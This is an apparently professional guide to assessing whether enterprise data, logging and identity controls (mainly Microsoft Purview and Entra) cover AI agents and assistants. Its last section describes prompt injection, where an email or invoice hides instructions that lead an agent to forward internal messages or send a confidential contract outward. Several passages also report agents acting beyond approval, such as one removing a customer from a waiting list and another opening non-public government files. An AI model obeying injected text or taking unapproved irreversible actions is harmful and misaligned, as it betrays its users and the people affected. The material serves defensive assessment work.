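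The argument resumed in March, when Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about further outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report that a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a user error to spread further than it should have. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that somebody had deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. It is unclear from the public evidence how much AI contributed to these outages.

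### Google's "Beyond Zero" proposal

In "Beyond Zero", Valente and Zalewski propose deciding whether to allow each action as it is attempted. Google's earlier model, BeyondCorp, checks the person and the device before allowing access to an application. Beyond Zero also considers what the user is working on, how sensitive the data is and what the user and agent have been doing recently. Fixed rules set a minimum level of protection, and an AI system adds further checks when an action looks unusual or risky. It can allow the action, refuse it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a reason, a manager's approval or a touch of a physical security key.

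In Valente and Zalewski's example, SalesGenie, an agent with permission to read sales reports, tries to open a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow it because the agent and its user both have valid credentials. Beyond Zero would challenge the request because a rule requires a relevant work assignment for documents this sensitive, and the user works only on a group of regional accounts. The user would have to confirm that she wanted the agent to open the document, then get approval from the team that owns it. If she failed these challenges and a fuller investigation found signs of data theft, the system would restrict her access.

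This would deal with the clerk's 37 irrelevant permissions better than a fixed role does, but it has considerable drawbacks. Checks must finish quickly enough not to delay work, so the company has to prepare much of the information in advance. It needs to classify its data and keep accurate records of every employee's role, team and current assignments. If a manager forgets to record that someone has joined a project, the system may obstruct legitimate work.

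The proposed system would also monitor staff closely. It could collect agents' prompts and plans, browser activity and information about files on employees' computers. In one scenario, it treats an administrator's searches for basic technical information as a sign that someone else may be using the account. An honest administrator learning a new system might make similar searches.

Companies other than Google would also need their software suppliers to cooperate. Valente and Zalewski call for common standards that would link each agent's action to a user and a task, and let a customer's own system make access decisions inside cloud services. They report no measurements of cost, delay or wrongful refusals. The challenges could also recreate approval fatigue if they appeared too often.

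Most organisations can adopt the fixed rules long before they adopt the AI system. A company could require a current work assignment before an agent opens the company's most sensitive files, limit the agent's access to that task, and grant permission to read records separately from permission to change them. These measures need reliable labels and project records, but not a model to judge every action.

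## Do data controls hold when an agent does the searching?

An assistant with delegated access can search every file its user can open, including forgotten ones that nobody meant to share so widely. Permission to open those forgotten files is latent access, which does little harm while nobody looks for them.

### How search brings up forgotten files

Suppose an employee has permission to open 60,000 files and opens 30 each working day (the figures are invented). Opening them all would take her 2,000 working days, or about eight years. If she picked files at random, she would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening a particular redundancy plan on any given day. An AI assistant can search an index of all 60,000 files in one query, so she might see the plan seconds after asking for help with next year's goals.

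Obscurity was never a strong control, even on these figures. If 2,000 employees picked files at random, about one a day would open the redundancy plan. In practice people mostly return to files they know, which protected the plan more than the size of the collection did. Ordinary search had already weakened this protection, but EPC Group, a Microsoft consultancy, points out that search needed "a query and a guess", so an employee had to suspect that the plan existed before she could look for it.

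Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells software for monitoring agents, says the company has seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). The quote doesn't show how often this happens, but it can happen without any special flaw in the agent.

Agents with their own accounts can start out safer. Microsoft says that an agent instance in Agent 365 can open a file only if someone has explicitly shared the file with it. Latent access is therefore mainly a problem for assistants and for stand-alone agents that an administrator has given broad permissions.

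### Running an oversharing assessment

Oversharing means that data is open to more people or agents than need it. An assessor looks for it in five steps, starting with the choice of sites. Microsoft runs a default scan each week on an organisation's 100 most active SharePoint sites. These are sensible places to look for files that Copilot will use often, but a forgotten personnel folder is more likely to be on a less active site. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* recommends custom scans of the sites with the most sensitive content. The assessor should also scan sites whose owners have left.

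Next, the assessor lists who can open what. Access is often too broad because of a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which covers the entire staff. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* also describes folders that are open to more people than the restricted library that contains them. An assessor who checks only the library's permissions would miss those folders.

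The third step is to find the sensitive content. Software can recognise a card number by its format, and trained classifiers can recognise some kinds of document. A redundancy plan may contain nothing with a fixed format, so the assessor should also ask the personnel, legal and finance departments where they keep such files.

The assessor then compares who has access with who needs it. This step is slow because a scan can show that 4,000 people can open a folder, but usually only the folder's owner knows which 12 of them should. According to EPC Group, administrators can start up to 1,000 site access reviews a month from Microsoft's site permissions report and need scripts for more. A company with 5,000 sites would take five months to review them all from the report alone.

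Finally, the company restricts, labels or deletes what the assessor found. Removing the whole-company group from a folder fixes the cause. Microsoft also offers a quicker measure, Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a site from Copilot without changing anyone's permissions, though EPC Group says the change can take over a week to reach Copilot on a site with more than 500,000 items. Bulletproof includes a related setting, Restricted SharePoint Search, in its data exposure assessment but describes it as temporary and "not a security boundary". Deletion is the most complete remedy for files that nobody needs and the company has no legal duty to keep.

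Oversharing returns as staff create files, join groups and send links, so Microsoft advises companies to repeat the assessment.

### Microsoft's readiness check

Microsoft's *Verify Data Protection Readiness for AI Workloads* sets out a broader check for organisations to complete before they turn on Copilot or deploy agents.

| Area | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity labels | The organisation has a set of labels and has published it to the people who will use Copilot |
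| Label coverage | New documents receive a default label, and automatic rules label existing files |
| Access | Permissions on sites, folders and Teams channels follow least privilege |
| Devices | Every device that staff will use with Copilot is enrolled for data loss prevention (DLP) |
| Staff behaviour | Software that looks for insider threats is already recording what normal activity looks like |

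The check also asks whether rules on keeping and deleting records cover content that AI generates.

None of the conditions has a numerical threshold. An administrator can confirm most of them by looking at settings, but the access condition requires something like the full oversharing assessment. Microsoft rates the readiness check as low-effort and the oversharing assessment as medium-effort, so a client short of time may be tempted to mark the access condition as met without doing the assessment. The label condition has a similar weakness. A company could pass by switching on automatic labelling and still have millions of old files that the rules did not recognise. An assessor should report the share of sensitive files that have a label and the method used to estimate it.

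### How much data is overshared

Most published measurements come from companies that sell a remedy.

| Who measured | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric AI, a data security company | More than 550 million records | 16% of business-critical data overshared; about 802,000 files at risk per organisation |
| EPC Group | The large Copilot deployments it audited | 80% of tenants had material oversharing |
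| A firm whose analysis Collab365 Spaces summarises | More than 700 reviews of tenants | Typically 150 to 300 overshared sites in a large tenant; 40% to 60% of sites with at least one sign of oversharing |

The first two rows come from MyWorkDrive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Oversharing*, a vendor's article, and the third comes from Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot makes overshared SharePoint content easier to find* (2026).

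Concentric AI's two figures imply that the average organisation in its sample had about five million business-critical files, so the sample probably leans towards large companies. The consultancies' clients had asked for a review, perhaps because they already suspected a problem. The three rows also measure different things. A tenant with one badly shared folder might count towards EPC Group's 80% even if only a tiny fraction of its data is exposed.

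Press reports give larger numbers. TechRadar reports that 57% of data shared across whole organisations contained privileged information. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* reports an average of three million sensitive records per organisation "shared externally", more than half of all shared files. The figures are similar enough that they may come from the same research, so they should not count as two confirmations. The wording also differs. TechRadar describes data open to all staff, which becomes riskier when a company adopts an assistant, while Help Net Security describes files open to outsiders, which are a leak with or without AI.

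All these studies measure exposure, not how often an assistant has shown an overshared file to the wrong person. They are good evidence that oversharing is common in large companies, but a client needs its own scan to find out how much oversharing it has.

### Whether a label survives

A sensitivity label marks a file, and it can also encrypt the file and limit what each reader may do with it. For encrypted files, Microsoft says that Copilot checks whether the user has the right to copy text as well as view it. If the user can only view the file, Copilot will link to it but not summarise it. A label that only marks a file does not by itself stop Copilot from summarising it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" while no data loss prevention (DLP) rule for Copilot refers to that label.

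When an agent turns labelled files into something new, the result depends on the product.

| Product | Label on new content |
|---|---|
| Copilot | The highest label among the sources |
| Copilot Cowork, which carries out long tasks across several programs | The highest label among the sources, in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook |
| Agents built in Copilot Studio | The highest label among the sources, in Word and PowerPoint |
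| Agent 365 instances | None, and no encryption |

The behavior in the first row is recent for many files. Copilot in Word has passed on labels since 2024, but Microsoft extended this to Copilot-generated files in general only on 1 July 2026, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). To test it, Kusenberg asked Copilot to combine documents about a fictional acquisition into a Word report. He left the label settings alone, and the report was labeled "Highly Confidential". Copilot's statement that it had kept the classification was only generated text, so he confirmed the label in Word. This was one test of one file type, and Kusenberg warns against assuming that every agent behaves the same way.

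The last row matters most for the invoice agent. If the agent runs as an Agent 365 instance and copies a price from a confidential contract into a summary, the summary has no label, so any rule that checks for the label will let it through.

Choosing the highest label also has a limit that would be hard to fix with a software update. Kusenberg calls this rule classification by provenance, because it labels information according to where it came from, without reassessing the content. Suppose one "Internal" file lists the offices whose leases end next year and another lists the teams in each office. A summary that combines them might reveal which teams are likely to move or lose their jobs, but it would still be labelled "Internal". The rule can also label a report too strictly, marking it "Highly Confidential" because it contains one phone number from a secret file.

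Some labels never reach the agent. Microsoft says that files do not inherit the label of the site that holds them, and that Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams chats or those on data from outside plugins. A company that has labelled its sites but not its files may therefore have much less protection than its administrators think. A newer exception is audio. According to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026), a spoken summary has no label while it stays in a Copilot notebook, but gets one when the user saves it to OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage.

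Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions inside a Teams channel. It checks the permissions of the person who asks, but not those of everyone else in the channel. As a result, it can post a summary of a file that some readers aren't allowed to open. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off.

### What DLP inspects

The main uses of DLP rules for Copilot are to stop it using files and emails that have certain labels, and to check the text of prompts for patterns such as passport numbers. An assessor can look up the gaps in the label rule in advance. Microsoft says the rule covers only files in SharePoint and OneDrive and emails sent since the start of 2025, and does not cover calendar invitations.

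A DLP rule can keep Copilot from summarising a file, but the file can still appear in the list of sources beneath Copilot's answer. In the comic sketch that John describes, the assistant finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". An employee could learn a good deal from that title alone.

Uploads also get around the rules, because DLP checks the text a user types into a prompt but not the contents of attached files. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) reported on 1 December that uploaded and linked files would remain unscanned until a preview Microsoft had announced became available. Most of the features announced at the same conference were due in preview in January 2027. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) gives the same month for a rule that would let Cowork exclude sensitive files even if they are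 unlabeled. That would reduce the dependence on labels, the main weakness of the present rules.

A company may also have a rule that blocks nothing, because Microsoft's default policy for sensitive prompts starts in simulation mode and only records what it finds. Other companies can't switch on the rule for labelled files because they lack the licence. According to Bertram, that rule needs Microsoft 365 E5 or an equivalent add-on, and the cheaper E3 licence with Copilot is not enough.

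### Which agent channels the rules cover

Employees mostly send data out by email, file sharing or the web. An agent also sends data to tools, its own memory and other agents. Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365 lists which of these channels data loss prevention (DLP) can block and which the audit log records.

| Channel | DLP can block | Audit log records |
|---|---|---|
| Between people and the agent, by Teams, email or shared files | Yes | Yes |
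| From the agent to its tools | Not listed | Yes |
| From one agent to another | Not listed | Yes |
| The agent's memory | Not listed | Not listed |

Suppose the invoice agent sends a supplier's bank details to an outside currency tool. A rule that blocks those details in email may not apply. The company could find the transfer in the log, but only after the data had left. An attacker could use the same route by planting instructions in an invoice. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every tool the agent can call and what data each one receives.

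A block can cause problems even when it works. Microsoft says that an agent instance is "unaware of the block action", so its owner has to monitor the policy and understand how it affects later steps. For example, if the policy blocks an agent's message to a supplier, the agent might record the query as sent and move on to the payment.

Data controls can fail simply because nobody has applied them to the agent. New employees usually come under DLP policies through their groups, but Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that new agents aren't covered automatically in the same way. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* calls the assumption that existing policies cover new agents "the most common gap", though it gives no figures. Administrators can name each agent in a policy or put agents in a security group that the policy covers. An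 assessor can check coverage by comparing the agents created in the past three months with the membership of those groups.

Some agents have no such setting. The same Microsoft guide says that agents in Security Copilot, its assistant for security analysts, support data classification but not DLP, and that Anthropic's Claude Enterprise has no information protection in Purview. Microsoft calls this "a coverage boundary, not a configuration gap" and advises administrators to document it, rely on detection and accept the remaining risk. The distinction helps identify who can fix the problem, but the assessor should still report a gap, because the control does not do what the client needs. The client can also keep sensitive data away from that agent, which is often better than accepting the risk.

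The documentation is not always consistent. The guide lists DLP among Channel Agent's features, while another Microsoft page says that a DLP policy can't prevent Channel Agent from summarising labelled files. Both may be true if DLP covers something else in the channel, but an administrator who read only the guide could reasonably expect DLP to block those summaries.

Coverage is also changing month by month. Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, reported the extension of DLP to Cowork in November 2026. Microsoft announced in October (*MC1302905*, 2026) that it had paused a plan to build Purview's protections into its toolkit for agent developers. A finding that a feature is missing should include the date the assessor checked.

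### The Copilot labelling fault

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails that DLP policies should have kept from it. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

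The direct harm was probably limited, because Copilot drew on users' own folders and summarized messages they could already read. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that inboxes were unaffected, although a sent message may include the earlier emails in its thread. The fault still broke a rule about what the AI system could process, and some companies adopt such rules for legal or contractual reasons.

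The customers' settings were correct, so an assessor who inspected the label and the DLP policy on 1 February would have recorded a working control. Even the specialist who wrote the article for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros did not notice that his own tenant was affected until a reader's comment alerted him. He then sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny" with a "Confidential" label and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The fix had already reached his tenant by then, so his test could only confirm that the repair worked.

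Testing a policy's effect shows more than checking its settings, but only if the test is done carefully. Bertram recommends asking Copilot a question before the policy exists, saving the answer, and asking the same question once the policy is in force. Without the first answer, the assessor can't tell whether the policy blocked the file or Copilot failed to find it. The tester must also have permission to open the file, since a lack of permission could otherwise explain the result. Microsoft says a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a test run too early may fail even if the policy is set up correctly.

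The test also has to cover more than one location, because a tester who put a labelled email only in the inbox would have seen the policy work throughout the fault. A reasonable set of test items would cover the inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, a SharePoint file and an uploaded copy of that file. The client can keep these items and repeat the questions every month, because Microsoft can change Copilot's code even when the client's settings stay the same.

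### Whether restrictions make agents less useful

An assistant that can read less will answer fewer questions. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* rates the effect on users as high because Copilot will refuse some of their requests. Cleaning up permissions may also inconvenience people who rely on access that nobody meant to give them.

Microsoft replies that tidier data produces better answers. In its training slides, Microsoft promises "higher-quality Copilot responses" from its governance tools, which can hide out-of-date content from the assistant. This is plausible for old drafts and duplicates, since an assistant that can't find last year's price list can't quote it by mistake. The reply is weaker when the hidden file is current and relevant. For example, a manager preparing a bid may need the cost figures that a DLP rule keeps from Copilot.

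Removing access from people who don't need a file barely affects them and leaves the assistant fully useful to those who do. The other restrictions a company can choose also affect people with a legitimate need. Bertram compares four of these restrictions.

| Control | What it stops | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without the right to copy | Copilot processing the content anywhere | The ability to copy text from the file |
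| Double Key Encryption, with one key held by the client | Microsoft opening the file alone | Little directly, but the company has to run a key service |
| DLP rule for Copilot | Copilot processing the content | Nothing outside Copilot |
| A label setting that blocks content analysis | Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not in Teams or Copilot Chat | Text prediction and some security prompts |

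It makes sense to correct permissions first and reserve DLP rules for a few labels whose contents no AI system should process. It also helps to show users a clear message when DLP blocks content. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that administrators can now include a link in that message. The link could lead to an explanation or a way to request an exception. If many staff request exceptions to the same rule, the rule is probably too broad.

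Leaving data exposed can also delay the use of an assistant. In a 2026 survey by CoreView, which sells Microsoft 365 management tools, 73% of senior executives said they had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView links the delays to worries about exposed data. Microsoft suggests deploying Copilot while the clean-up continues, with each group of employees receiving it once the protections for their accounts and devices are in place. The first groups should be people with narrow access, because a permission mistake elsewhere in the company will expose less through them.

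## Can existing monitoring show what an agent did?

When a control fails to block an agent's action, the company depends on its logs and alerts. An assessor should test detection, attribution and reconstruction separately, because monitoring can succeed at one and fail at another. Detection means noticing harmful activity in time to act. Attribution means linking the activity to the right agent and the right person. Reconstruction means working out afterwards what the agent read, what it did next and what changed.

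*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) describes incidents from 2026 in which response times varied widely. The UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within an hour. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. Investigators later found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which shows how much activity investigators may have to reconstruct. In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal on 18 June, and nobody notified the agency Services Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks later. A typical company has less experience with agents than OpenAI or the Institute, so it should not assume it would do better.

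### When the log shows only the person

When an assistant uses delegated access, some logs record the user but not the agent. *Gaps, Limitations & Roadmap* (2026), an independent practitioner's list of weaknesses in Microsoft's tools, reported this problem in March. It adds that when an agent uses its builder's credentials, the log may show only a service account, not the person who gave the instruction. Shamir (2026) warns in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* that the person who started an agent and the identity it used may differ, so an investigator needs to know both.

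Agent identities narrow this gap. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (May 2026), Graeber examined an email that a test agent had sent on his behalf. The mail system's audit record had separate fields for the agent and the user, but the network address in it belonged to Microsoft, not to the computer that made the request. Graeber found the true address in a second log and the agent's name in a third, and joined the records through an identifier they shared. No field explicitly showed that the agent had been acting for a user, so he inferred it from two other values.

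The record was poorer in another of Graeber's tests, in which an agent running on its own account added a new credential to an agent blueprint. The audit record labelled the agent "notAgentic", gave no network address and shared no request identifier with the other logs. He had to match the records by the agent's account number and the time, and the times differed by about a minute. Matching this way is manageable for one action, but an agent that makes hundreds of requests a minute would leave many possible matches.

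Microsoft tells administrators to find agents' actions by searching for any value other than "notAgentic", but that search would have missed the change. Agent identities were still in preview, and Microsoft may have corrected the label since. An assessor can check by having a harmless test agent make a change and reading the resulting record.

### Two entries for the same event

The entries below are invented. Both record an invoice agent changing a supplier's bank account number at night.

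| Field | Entry that does not support an investigation | Entry that does |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 | 02:14:07 |
| Agent | Blank | Invoice agent 3 |
| User | Dana Reyes | Dana Reyes, who scheduled the task |
| Instruction | Blank | "Process today's invoices", task 5519 |
| Tool call | Update record | Supplier database: change bank account |
| Data touched | Supplier 2217 | Supplier 2217, with old and new account numbers; invoice 8841, read four seconds earlier |
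| Approval | Blank | None; rule 12 allowed the change |
| Result | Success | Success |
| Request number | Blank | 70316, also in the sign-in log |

An investigator reading the first entry would probably start by asking Reyes why she was changing bank details at two in the morning. The second entry lists invoice 8841, which may contain a planted instruction, and rule 12, which let the agent make the change without approval. It also records the old account number, so the company can restore it.

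OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends similar fields as a minimum, along with each action's destination and any control's decision to allow or block it. Goli argues that a separate policy system, not the model's own reasoning, should make and record that decision.

Recording more also has drawbacks. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find what matters. Logged prompts can contain salaries or medical details, which makes the log another store of confidential data. OpenAI suggests keeping references to documents and a record of decisions instead of copying everything. This works for the invoice agent only if the company keeps invoice 8841, unaltered, for as long as it keeps the log.

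How long the company keeps its records matters too. Microsoft retains its risk detections for agents for up to 90 days. A company that learned of an incident after 12 weeks would have about six days left to read the earliest detections, unless it had already exported them.

### The Copilot audit-log flaw

A log can have all the right fields and still be missing entries. In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without recording that it had opened the file. He found this by chance while testing a Pistachio product that relied on the log.

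According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft updated Copilot directly, so customers had nothing to install. It did not list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also describe the flaw, but both centre on Korman's discovery, so they add little independent confirmation.

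The fix changed how Copilot records new activity. Nothing in Korman's account suggests that Microsoft restored the missing entries, so organisations can't use a log from before 18 August 2025 to prove that Copilot did not access a file. Korman says that any organisation with Copilot licences probably has an inaccurate log. He found that entries could go missing by chance but did not measure how often, so "possibly" would be safer than "probably".

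Investigators can also overlook entries that do exist. Copilot's use of a file normally appears as a Copilot interaction rather than ordinary file access, so a search for file access alone would miss it.

Testing a log once isn't enough either. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how Datadog created an agent in 2025, changed its settings and waited a day for the records to appear. Four kinds of administrative change left no record, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but in November records of two were missing again. Logging for those two was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

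An assessor can use the same method by performing each important action, waiting a day and comparing the log with the supplier's list of recorded events. The client should repeat the test regularly, as with DLP rules.

### Why alerts designed for people misfire

Many alerts for staff rely on the fact that most people work during the day, sign in from a few places and open a limited number of files. An invoice agent that reads thousands of files every night would trigger both a volume alert and a working-hours alert each time. Analysts would soon be tempted to exclude its account from both rules, and a real theft through that account might then trigger no alert.

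Alerts can also fail to fire from the start. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules may not recognise the new agent account types, so sign-ins would be logged without any rule examining them. Microsoft rates the fix as low-effort, but its documentation uses the label "agent ID user" inconsistently. The monitoring page applies it to agent identities, while the reference documentation applies it to agents' paired user accounts. An administrator who copies the wrong label could monitor the wrong accounts, so the new rule is worth testing with a sign-in from a known agent.

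In some ways agents are easier to monitor than people. Graeber expects an agent's network address and software to vary less than a person's, so a change in either is more informative. Microsoft compares each agent with its own normal activity, not with a human working day. The table lists four of Microsoft's signals, each with an example of a harmless cause.

| Signal | What it may indicate | A harmless cause to rule out |
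|---|---|---|
| Access to an unfamiliar resource | An attacker is using the agent to reach data outside its purpose | The company has given the agent a new task |
| A spike in sign-ins | An attacker is using automated tools | Invoices arrive in bulk at the end of the month |
| Failed attempts at access | Someone is trying a stolen token on other services | An administrator has removed one of the agent's permissions |
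| A sign-in on behalf of a risky user | An attacker is using a stolen user account to exploit the agent | The user is travelling |

Entra also flags agents that an administrator has marked as compromised and activity that matches known attack patterns.

These signals need a history for comparison. A new agent has none, and an agent that exists for one afternoon may never build one. The signals may also miss harm that looks like normal work. When the invoice agent changed a bank account at 02:14, it used a familiar database, made a normal number of sign-ins and had no failed attempts.

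To catch that change, the company needs a rule about the business process, such as an alert when an agent changes a supplier's bank details and pays that supplier on the same day. Microsoft includes custom rules for agents in its workshop and rates them medium effort. In *Security as the core primitive*, Oberoi (2025) announced a preview of a different measure for data leaks, in which Purview assigns each agent a risk level based on how it handles sensitive data.

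### From a warning to a block

An alert does not stop an agent. Entra keeps issuing tokens to a high-risk agent unless a Conditional Access policy blocks it, so Microsoft describes risk detection and the blocking policy as "operationally inseparable".

Even with both in place, the block may come late. Microsoft's documentation labels every risk detection for agents "offline". In Microsoft's identity products, the term usually means that the system calculates a risk after the sign-in instead of during it. If that is what it means here, a detection can prevent the agent's next token but not the one that raised suspicion. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) took the label as a sign that the feature might not be fully enabled, but the usual meaning is more likely.

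Suppose an agent receives a one-hour token at 02:00 and starts copying files it doesn't need at 02:05. Entra marks the agent as high-risk at 02:30, and the policy blocks any new token. The agent can continue copying until its existing token expires at 03:00, unless someone revokes that token or the file service checks again.

An assessor can test most of this sequence with a harmless agent. Microsoft's report on risky agents has a "Confirm compromise" option, which sets an agent's risk to high. If the test agent can still obtain a new token, the policy isn't working. The assessor should also ask how analysts close false alarms. "Confirm safe" trains the system not to flag similar activity, while "Dismiss risk" closes the warning but allows the system to flag such activity again. An analyst who routinely chooses "Confirm safe" could gradually weaken detection.

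### Stopping an agent

An agent's sponsor and owner may both be asleep when it misbehaves. For an agent that can move money, it makes sense to let the analyst on duty stop it without waiting for either of them. Microsoft warns that if an agent has no owner, an attacker could keep access until the next manual directory audit instead of for only a few minutes. OpenAI advises companies to write down who responds, how they stop the agent and what has to happen before it resumes.

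Stopping an agent's work and removing its access are separate steps. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Okta has no automatic kill switch for agents, so an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. Tokens already issued remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

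Practical details can also slow the response. Datadog Security Labs reported in July 2026 that administrators had to use Entra's administration site to disable an agent, but Graeber had published a command for doing so. A company that plans to disable agents by script should test the script in advance. Graeber's remedy also included deleting the unauthorised credential and withdrawing the permission that had let the agent create it. An attacker could still use the credential if the company only disabled the agent.

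Stopping an agent suddenly may also cause harm. The invoice agent might have paid half a batch of suppliers but not yet recorded the payments, so staff who take over could pay them twice. For agents that a business depends on, NHI Management Group suggests a staged response, such as isolating sensitive tools, preserving the agent's state and limiting it to read-only access, though it says there is no universal standard yet. Read-only access would help if the agent were damaging records, but not if it were leaking them.

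### Reversing what it did

In August, ASD (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks for kill switches and rollback that can "restore the last known safe state". Rollback can mean returning an agent to an earlier version or reversing the effects of its actions. Returning to an earlier version may correct the agent's future behaviour, but it does not restore a customer the agent removed from a list. The company has to reverse each effect separately. It can restore a supplier's bank details if it has kept the old ones, and it can ask a bank to return a payment, though the bank may not succeed. It can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file once someone has read it.

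An assessor can ask the owner to list everything the agent can change and how staff would undo each change. If the owner can't say how staff would undo a change, the company should consider requiring approval before the agent makes it.

### Rehearsing an incident

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident talk through an invented one. For example, a supplier calls at six on a Friday evening to say its payment hasn't arrived. The staff discover that the invoice agent has changed three suppliers' bank details that week, and that its owner is on holiday. They must decide who will stop the agent, which payments they can still cancel and how to pay Monday's invoices.

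The exercise shouldn't assume an attacker. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor's article, argues that agent incidents often don't have one, so response plans built around finding one fit them badly. It also says that containment takes minutes but working out what the agent did takes longer. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests measuring the investigation time by picking a service account at random and timing how long staff take to find out what it has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach.

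OpenAI recommends holding drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. If staff only talk through a drill, they may all agree to disable the agent without realising that nobody on duty has permission to do it. The company should also actually stop a test agent and measure how long its last access token keeps working. Someone who did not watch the drill can then try to reconstruct what the agent did from the logs alone.

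## Which agent risks have no existing control to extend?

An assessor who checks a client's staff controls one by one will find the controls that fail for agents, but may miss risks that never had a staff control. For example, an agent might email a confidential contract to a stranger because an invoice contains a hidden instruction to do so. A clerk wouldn't follow that instruction, so companies had no reason to build a control against it, and there is no existing control to assess. The assessor has to start from a list of risks to find this kind of gap.

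### The OWASP checklist

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* with help from more than 100 experts and practitioners. The descriptions below draw on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and on Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026), slides by a co-lead of the list. The last column gives the nearest staff control, and the choice of control is partly a matter of judgement.

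| Risk | What goes wrong | Nearest staff control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text that the agent reads changes what it tries to do | None that transfers |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Permissions, which don't consider the purpose |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses or leaks credentials | Identity and access controls |
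| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plug-in or outside agent changes the agent's behaviour | Supplier reviews, which seldom cover the text a tool returns |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Isolation of untrusted programs |
| Memory and context poisoning | False content in the agent's memory affects later tasks | None that transfers |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Authentication between programs, which covers only the sender |
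| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Limits on automated processes |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | Staff training and approval rules |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts like a malicious insider | Monitoring for insider threats |

The list records what experts consider important, not how often each failure happens. An assessor with little time can use Sotiropoulos's suggestions on where to look first. For an assistant built into a product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, he picks goal hijack, memory poisoning and misplaced human trust. For agents that use outside tools, he adds the supply chain. He rates built-in assistants low in "risk complexity", though a simple assistant can still leak very sensitive data.

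### Instructions hidden in data

Goal hijack usually happens through prompt injection. The invoice agent's model receives the company's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the model has no fully reliable way to treat one part as instructions and another only as information.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an inbox in which one email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. If the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The agent has signed in properly and has permission to read and send mail, so the identity and access controls work as intended.

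The attack resembles phishing, in which a fraudulent message persuades a person to reveal a password or make a payment. Companies respond to phishing by training staff to recognise such messages and sending them fake ones for practice. An employee who falls for a fake may be more careful next time, but an agent normally starts its next task with the same model.

Developers train models to resist prompt injection. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry group of AI developers, describes training that teaches a model whose instructions to prioritize when they conflict. But the supplier, not the client, usually controls that training. The client can tell its agent to ignore instructions in emails, but the model receives this warning in the same stream of text as the attack.

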